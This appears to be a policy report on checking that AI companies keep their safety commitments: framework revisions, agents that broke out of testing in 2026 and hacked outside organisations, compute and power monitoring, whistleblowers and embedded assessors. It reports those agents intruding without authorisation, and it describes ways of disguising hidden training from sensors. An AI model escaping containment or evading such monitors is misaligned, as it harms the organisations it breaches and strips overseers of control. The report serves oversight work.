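A company can change a safety commitment instead of breaking it, and some frameworks specify in advance when it may do so. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it will first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, similarly allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

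A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a careless rival already offers a dangerous capability, a careful company that withholds it loses business without protecting anyone much. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that comparing risks can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. It also notes that nuclear energy and transport already use marginal risk, the extra risk that one more activity adds, but that measuring it against competitors is unusual.

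This reasoning causes trouble when several companies use it at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first unsafe model raises the chance of a biological attack by 10 percentage points, and a second adds only 1 point because attackers can already use the first. If two companies are each about to release such a model, and each expects the other to go ahead, both can claim that their own model adds only 1 point. Together the models add 11 points, but the companies' claims account for only 2. Stelling and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison could weaken standards collectively.

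These clauses also depend on what a company believes about safeguards that its rivals keep secret. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a false rumour of cheating can be enough to restart a race, and a rival-contingent clause would let a company act on such a rumour without breaking its commitment. A company could even choose to believe the rumour because it was convenient. OpenAI's promise to confirm the change first is therefore the part of its clause most worth checking, though OpenAI would do the confirming itself.

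In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. This was not defection, because Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and partner governments found out immediately and could respond.

It is less clear whether the revision was compatible with the Seoul commitments. Companies promised in Seoul to stop if a model's risks exceeded their thresholds, and that promise didn't depend on what rivals did. The commitments also let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. It is hard to say whether this allows a company to drop its promise to stop or only to move a threshold, and no body exists that could decide.

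xAI's revision was less transparent. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. The new version also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards with a statement that it "may" give vetted outsiders and government agencies fuller versions of its publications. A draft is not a binding promise, and xAI may have concluded that its original thresholds were badly chosen. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes of this kind, and without one an outsider can't distinguish a correction from a retreat. Publishing a new text without pointing out what has gone is a halfway case: the company discloses its current promise but leaves others to discover the departure from the old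 one.

### What authorities learned from the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody has shown that either company intended this, so the intrusions were accidents, but they provide a rare test of how much an authority can learn about events inside a frontier company.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents without being forced to. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agent had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported unauthorised access to three organisations. OpenAI later published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. But by its own account, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed, OpenAI might not have found out about the attack,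 and an authority relying on its reports wouldn't have either.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, just under four months after OpenAI's announcement, whereas the quickest of the export-control cases took 29 months to reach a charge. The investigators had an easier task in this case, because the company and its victim had already made the central event public.

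According to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted in response to the subpoenas that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the attorney general's office otherwise received only public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

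OpenAI objects that California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Even if the figure of 80 is accurate, it is hard to interpret. It might include many trivial episodes, and it can't be used to rank OpenAI against its rivals, because a company that monitors its agents closely will record more losses of control than one that barely monitors them. A count of prosecutions is a poor measure of bribery for the same reason. To interpret the number, the state would need the underlying records, which it says it can't get.

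Other states have also made demands. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint effort by several attorneys general, who contend that OpenAI failed to test its technology responsibly.

The European Commission was in the position of a partner government. The United States is the home government of both companies, and the Commission has authority over them because they sell their models in Europe. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel for complaints.

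OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the office was asking providers about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions covered whether companies run models in environments the models can't escape.

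*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites unnamed people who told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. In October it had asked both companies, among other things, whether the agents had breached any organisations based in the EU. This is about the most basic fact a partner government would want, yet the Commission still had to ask for it more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure.

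The companies did not volunteer enough information to California or the Commission, so each authority had to use a legal power to ask for more. A government without a comparable law would have had only the companies' published reports and whatever California or the Commission chose to share.

### Does European law reach testing?

The Commission may have the power to ask its questions but not to punish anyone. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the incidents as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment.

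The argument for the Commission starts from Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. According to Stanciuc, the people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It is hard to see why the Act would mention development if development never counted. A company could answer that the duty concerns models it goes on to sell, and that the Act does not cover an experimental model it never sells.

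The facts may matter as much as how the law is interpreted. The coalition that Pennsylvania joined says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, while California's complaint describes agents that OpenAI should have contained in its research environment. The difference may be minor for an American court hearing a claim about deception or public danger, but in Europe it could determine whether the AI Act applies. A company that was testing a model it already sold would also find the Act's exemption harder to invoke.

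If the companies' interpretation is accepted, a European regulator could act on a poor assessment of a finished product but not on most of what happens before release. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar gap, so governments could not simply rely on either text to enforce a frontier safety agreement.

### Promises with and without a penalty

California avoided the question of what its own AI law covers by suing under older laws. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each of those defendants would owe $200,000. The penalty could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer instead.

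The maximum penalties differ so much that it helps to express each one as how long a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would take to earn it.

| Commitment or law | Maximum penalty | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | n/a |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | n/a |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Under 2 seconds |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
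| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of yearly sales | 11 days |

For this company, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The week's lead worth $15 million would be unprofitable if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount exceeded 1%. The Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer under these rules, so companies can only guess how close to the maximum a fine would be.

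California's suit seeks fines, but its other demands may matter more. The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profit from the practices the state calls dangerous. In the deterrence rule, taking away the profit directly reduces the gain from cheating, and the amount taken grows with the gain instead of stopping at a fixed maximum. That profit would be difficult to calculate, though. A careless test may save time on a model that earns nothing for another year, and by then hundreds of other decisions will have contributed to the revenue.

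The White House accord of September 2026 includes promises of safety controls and audits but no penalties. This looks like a step back from SB 53, which at least penalizes companies for ignoring their own rules.

But a promise without a penalty can still have legal consequences if the company makes it in public. California argues, as part of its case, that OpenAI deceived people by assuring them it tested its models under strict controls when it did not. If a court accepts that argument, a prosecutor could use a company's public statements about the accord in the same way. The prosecutor would need to prove what the company actually did, and would have the same difficulty obtaining its internal records. The argument also would not work against a company that signed the accord and then said as little as possible about how it was carrying it out.

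## Technical designs for checking a company's AI computing

Training a frontier model requires running thousands of specialised chips for months. Those chips use electricity, exchange data and come from a few suppliers. Inspectors can therefore compare what a company says it computed with physical evidence of what its chips did, even if the company keeps its internal records from prosecutors.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could check that a company did the work it declared, that its known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that it has no large hidden ones. The plan covers work that needs thousands of chips for several months, because smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error. It is also designed to work even if a government helps conceal a violation, which is a harder case than an agreement between friendly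 governments.

### What inspectors could learn without seeing a company's secrets

Some of the evidence could come from the chips. Many AI chips have a feature called secure boot, which is meant to let a chip run only approved system software. That software could record which code and data produced each model and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip, so that any later change would be obvious. The software would also have to count the records, or the company could delete an incriminating one unnoticed.

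A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's data. Inspectors could test a company's model without seeing its weights or showing the company their test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted such safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

Signed records would give inspectors more information than any outside measurement, but current chips are probably not secure enough to rely on. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security features of Intel's and AMD's chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips would cost $120 billion.

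Inspectors could instead attach network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable. A tap near the chips would show most of what the chips were doing, but engineers would have to redesign some of the fastest connections in the data centre to fit one. The tap could also fill a one-terabyte drive in as little as a tenth of a second, so it could keep only a random sample of the data.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that taps the data centre's connection to the outside world. It computes a short code, called a hash, from each message, and any change to the message would change the hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the company stores the messages. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company must send the matching messages to a secure facility for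 checking. An optical splitter gives the company its own copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the company can confirm that no secrets are leaking. The device wouldn't prevent a hidden training run, but it should make it very hard to get the results out of the building unrecorded. It is only a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

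Inspectors can check whether declared work happened by repeating some of it. During training, a company saves copies of the model at intervals. The inspectors choose random pairs of consecutive copies, rerun the training between them with the declared code and data, and check that they get nearly the same result. They can also check inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions, by rerunning a sample of the questions and comparing the answers.

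Random sampling avoids the need to check every record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if one in every 1,000 was false. The chance would fall to 27% if only one in 10,000 was false.

To protect the company's secrets, this repeat work could take place on a separate group of chips. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, and the company would control what information left the building, which might be only "match" or "no match". But the hardware's results vary slightly from run to run, so even an honest repeat may not match exactly. Researchers have done few experiments on ruling out a convincing fake. Repeating the declared work also can't show whether the company was secretly doing other work.

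Power meters and other sensors can help check a company's AI computing by measuring chips from outside, without recording code or data. Very detailed readings can still leak secrets, however. Researchers have used physical signals like these to recover the structure and weights of AI models. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors read the sensors on site, with the company watching.

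### Tests of power sensors in 2026

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

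They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and tested detection software on each disguise after it had learned from only the other three. The software caught at least 99% of the hidden training for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a 90-day run would have taken four to ten months. A company competing with rivals might gain little from a hidden run that slow.

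A monitor can instead learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 chip running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 20,000 chips would raise about 55,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the readings before acting.

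The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording left out a permitted task, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. But if the recording included unpermitted training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test a monitor by running some training themselves, though Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every fault.

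A single power meter for the whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting the rhythm of training, in which thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Inspectors who judged each five-minute period separately would still get about three false alarms a day.

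The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale trials, the best disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. But the meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off.

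None of these three studies used measurements from a real data centre full of chips. They are also about whether training is happening, and a safety agreement would usually allow training. The sensors would be most useful if a company claimed its chips were only serving customers, or declared one training run while secretly doing another.

### A worked compute account

In a compute account, inspectors estimate how much work a company's chips did and subtract the work it declared. They estimate the work done by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it achieves (its utilization) and the number of seconds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud providers use this formula to report how much computing each customer receives.

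Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the company declares 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP remains unexplained. If the agreement requires safety tests for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, that would be enough to train two models that require testing.

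But this conclusion depends heavily on the 40% utilization figure. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and how well engineers have written the code.

| Utilization | Total computing (10^25 FLOP) | Unexplained (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 | None; the company declared more than its chips could do |
| 26% | 4.0 | 0 |
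| 30% | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 7.8 | 3.8 |

If utilization was below about 32%, the unexplained amount was too small to train even one model that needed testing. A company could therefore explain the whole gap by saying its code was inefficient.

A power meter could test that explanation by showing when the chips were busy. At 40% utilization, all 20,000 chips would finish the declared work in about 58 days. If the meter shows that they were idle for the other 32 days, the declared work accounts for all the computing. If they were busy for all 90 days, either the company did other work or the declared work ran very slowly. The inspectors could then re-run part of the declared code and time it. If its utilization was between 38% and 42%, slow code could not plausibly explain the extra time, and between 1.9 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would remain unexplained.

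An inspector who assumes too high a utilization will suspect honest companies. If the inspector assumed 50%, a company that achieved 30% and declared all of its work would appear to be hiding 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest giving companies technical help to reach the efficiency inspectors expect. Both sides would also need to agree on how to count repeated operations. Chips often redo a calculation during training because that is quicker than fetching a stored result. These repeats use power without adding anything to the model.

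Even a real gap wouldn't prove that the company had trained a secret model. Its staff may have forgotten to declare failed runs or hundreds of small experiments. The account gives inspectors a reason to ask for records of such work, and a rough total for the computing those records should show.

### Finding the chips

A compute account leaves out any chips that the inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail as smaller sites became capable of a violation. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites, and matched only 15% of the chips to particular ones. Satellite images reliably show data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for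 about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the American export-control agency could pick chips from the registry at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a company had diverted 2,000 of its 20,000 chips, 30 random requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. The disruption should be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056.

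Officials can also check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometres away, which rules out China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the network may be busy.

These checks would be fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia is developing its own version. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported AI chips.

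A location check doesn't work while a chip is in a box or a warehouse. It also relies on the chip's identifying key staying secret, since anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead, which officials would record before the chip is sold and measure again at each check.

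For an AI safety agreement, a chip's location matters mainly if a company has moved work to a country outside the agreement. Even a correct location doesn't show what the chip is doing or who is using it, because a customer can rent chips in another country without moving them. To find that out, inspectors would need the cloud provider's bills and usage logs. A customer could also split its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

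### What is ready, and what people could do instead

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied would need years of research. Baker and colleagues similarly thought in 2025 that companies could probably get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found that international proposals depended on technologies that nobody had yet developed to the necessary standard, including ways for chips to measure their own use and prove how a company had trained a model.

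Location checks are closer to use. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the checks would take two to four years, and Avellar and Grunewald estimated in 2026 that they would take about one more year. These estimates are consistent, and Nvidia's work on the technology makes them more believable.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare these plans with a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues. All three include inspectors, cameras, a chip registry, security features in chips and monitoring devices outside the chips. The plans by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart also call for re-running declared work and having companies report how much computing they use. According to the comparison, Harack and colleagues' proposal includes neither measure but would require an authority's approval before training begins.

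Physical inspection could replace much of the missing technology for finding chips. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without waiting for secure location checks. Inspectors can also confirm that a chip is switched off. But they can't tell which model a running chip is training by looking at it, so they would also need to see the company's code and records. That would put the company's secrets at risk, so Harack and colleagues consider physically isolating auditors who volunteer for the work.

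Simple equipment could also make some checks unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. They could still run a model that answers customers' questions, which requires moving little data in or out, but would be inefficient for joining a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. The limit would not ensure that the company had tested the model it was running.

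### Which breaches would show

The breaches below are ordered roughly by how visible they would be to outsiders using the tools described so far. The order is a judgement based on how much computing each breach uses and whether anyone outside the company would have a record of it.

| Breach | Likely trace | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training run on thousands of chips | Months of unexplained power use and computing | High |
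| Undeclared data centre | Missing chips, power supply, satellite images | High if large, low if small |
| Declared chips moved abroad | Failed location checks or return requests | Fairly high |
| Further training of a model on a few chips | A small amount of extra computing | Low |
| Undisclosed use of a new model inside the company | Computing that resembles ordinary inference | Low |
| Weakened safeguard | Different answers to some questions | Very low |
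| Skipped or careless safety test | Slightly less computing than promised | Almost none |

A compute account, like electricity records, would miss a skipped test because the test is too small. Testing a model on 100 chips for ten days would take 24,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), while the company in the worked example had 43.2 million available. If inspectors knew the company's utilization only to within two percentage points, their margin of error would be about 2.2 million chip-hours, or 90 times the size of the test.

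Undisclosed internal use could involve far more computing and still be hard to notice. A power sensor can distinguish inference from training, but there is no evidence that it can distinguish use by customers from use by the company's own researchers. A tap at the edge of the data centre would work better if staff used the model from their offices, because their questions and the model's answers would pass through the tap. But an AI agent doing research entirely within the data centre might send nothing through the tap until it had finished.

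An agreement can make skipped tests easier to detect by requiring companies to prove they ran them. Baker and colleagues note that confirming what a company did takes less checking than ruling out everything it might have done. The company could file a signed record of each test with the date, the results and a hash of the tested model. It would also file a hash of every model it uses, whether for customers or internally, so a model without a matching test record would be easy to spot. A company that had privately decided a new model was only an update would have to defend that decision to its partners.

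The hashes would also help inspectors check safeguards, because retraining a model after testing would change its hash. Many safeguards are separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers, so these would need hashes too. Inspectors could then re-run a sample of real conversations to check that the company was using the versions it had declared.

None of this shows whether a test was any good, since a company could accurately record a careless test. Scher and Thiergart warn that even if engineers solve the security problems, many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify because the science of testing is at such an early stage.

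### When the home government is willing but inattentive

Much of the difficulty in these designs comes from assuming that a government might order its chipmakers and cloud providers to help with a deception. An inattentive government wouldn't do that, so its partners could rely on a chipmaker's description of its products or a cloud provider's bills instead of taking chips apart to look for hidden flaws. Baker and colleagues point out that outside power sensors are unnecessary if inspectors can trust the chips' own measurements.

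But a company that owns its data centres controls those measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could report false readings or replay old ones. A sealed meter would still be useful at these sites, even if the home government were honest.

The bigger problem is that somebody has to read the results and act on them. According to *5G CATS* (2026), Nvidia's opt-in system only reports whether a chip is in the permitted region, and leaves any action to the exporter or a regulator. Avellar and Grunewald say that the American export-control agency already struggles to enforce its rules with a small budget and outdated technology. They recommend giving more of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors.

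If a sensor detects 95% of violations but the home government investigates only one alert in ten, the company's chance of being caught is 9.5%, just below the 10% at which cheating breaks even in the earlier example. Even a perfect sensor would raise that chance only to 10%. Sending the same alerts to a partner government that independently investigates half of them would raise it to about 52%.

Designs that automatically send evidence to the partner governments therefore work best when officials are inattentive. Meters and network taps could send alerts and hashes to several governments at once. A random draw that everyone can verify could select chips for return without waiting for an official to request them. Twice-yearly reports to a single agency would work less well because they could sit unread for months.

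Partners would still depend on the home government to enter a building or impose a fine. Baker and colleagues suggest that partners respond to unclear evidence in steps, starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, closer checks or a temporary shutdown of the chips. They also suggest that a government's failure to report a violation it should have noticed could be a sign of complicity. That inference would often be unfair between friendly governments, because an official may not have opened the alert. A partner that had received the same alert could send it again and ask for a reply within 30 days before drawing any conclusion.

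## Inside access: employees, embedded assessors and partner inspectors

A skipped safety test is almost invisible in a company's record of computing use, but the people who should have run it know that they didn't. Partner governments could learn about it from those employees, from outside assessors working inside the company, or from their own inspectors. How much each can reveal depends on who pays them, who may publish their findings, who can block publication, and whether anyone then has to act.

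### Employees

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate checks. In a whistleblower programme, employees would report privately to the verifying body, and only about breaches of the agreement, so they would not reveal the company's other secrets. How well this works depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are.

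Suppose each person who knows about the cheating has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If four people know, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11%. If twenty know, it is 46%. In the earlier example, cheating stopped being profitable at a 10% chance of being caught, so even four insiders might deter the company if somebody acts on every report. If the home government investigates only half of the reports, the chance with four insiders falls below 6%. Colleagues tend to share an outlook, so if one stays silent, the others probably will too. A company can also limit the number of people who know.

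Inspectors can interview staff without waiting for someone to come forward. They question people separately and look for inconsistencies, which works unless the staff involved can lie convincingly. If a manager rushed the testers, their report can leave out the lack of time without saying anything false, but they would have to lie to hide it from an inspector who asked how many days they had needed and how many they got. Interviewing the whole team also protects anyone who talks, because the company can't tell who it was.

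California and the EU both protect employees who report breaches of their AI laws. California does this through SB 53, and the EU through its 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders |
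| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to investigate | The company or a public authority; the press in limited cases |
| Response they can expect | Monthly updates on anonymous internal reports at large developers | An answer within three months, or six in some cases |
| If the company punishes them | It must prove that it had independent reasons | It must prove that it had other reasons |
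| Reward | None | None |

SB 53 is narrower, though California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking to a public agency. Neither system fits an international agreement well. A tester in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among those an employee may tell, and a European employment rule would do little to help a tester dismissed in California. The former employee who exposed Toshiba Machine wrote to the chair of an international body. An AI agreement could name a similar recipient, and each member could protect its residents who report to that recipient.

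### Why staff stay silent

Many employees of AI companies own shares or expect to receive them. An employee who loses their job for reporting a violation may also lose unvested shares, and a scandal would reduce the value of any they keep. Reporting anonymously helps protect the job and the unvested shares, but not the share price. Some staff may also believe that their company is more careful than its rivals, and that exposing it would send business to them.

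Companies have also used employees' shares to keep them quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. California and the EU now bar companies from using secrecy agreements to punish people for making reports that the law protects. But an employee may not know exactly which reports are protected, and could lose a lot of money by getting it wrong.

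Rewards could offset some of these losses. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Suppose an AI tester would lose $3 million in pay and shares by reporting, and has a 20% chance of receiving a reward. The reward would have to exceed $15 million for reporting to be financially worthwhile. At a 30% share, the fine would have to exceed $50 million, fifty times the maximum for one violation under SB 53. If legal protection cut the tester's expected loss to $1 million, a fine of about $17 million would be enough.

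A reward also gives staff a reason to wait for a small breach to grow, or to report an honest mistake to the authorities before the company has had a chance to fix it. Paying a fixed sum for early reports would reduce the first problem. Partner governments could pay it themselves, so that staff would be rewarded even if the home government decided not to impose a fine.

### Assessors inside the company

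An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator given employee-like access inside an AI company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give ongoing access to a team whose tasks would include checking whether the company kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared these assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but Anthropic let these assessors in voluntarily and chose them itself.

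In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that the nonprofit METR had begun this work and would publish its results. Under the company's criteria, evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that their access to tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

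Earlier arrangements gave companies more control. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto it entirely.

OpenAI followed with four agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks differ:

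- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce will study how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

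Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. It sees the report before release and can ask for redactions. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives or to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings. The terms do not mention sending the findings to any government.

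Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One rule in the agreement would seriously hinder a search for hidden breaches. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If a tester told Apollo that a manager had cut a test short, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed the accusation against itself or Apollo found records that supported it. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

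| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people; Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may have removed | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models |
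| What the assessor may reveal about these limits | Whether redactions mattered to its findings | How redactions and refusals to confirm information affect its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most here, because it would stop Transluce from writing about an untested model that a company secretly used for its own research. OpenAI's board committee would still learn of it.

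Companies also have some control over when assessors' findings are published. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a weakness that criminals could exploit, as it does for ordinary software flaws. There is much less reason to delay a report that the company skipped a test, because the delay would mainly protect the company. An agreement could allow delays only for the technical details of a flaw, and let assessors tell governments about the flaw immediately.

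Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance.

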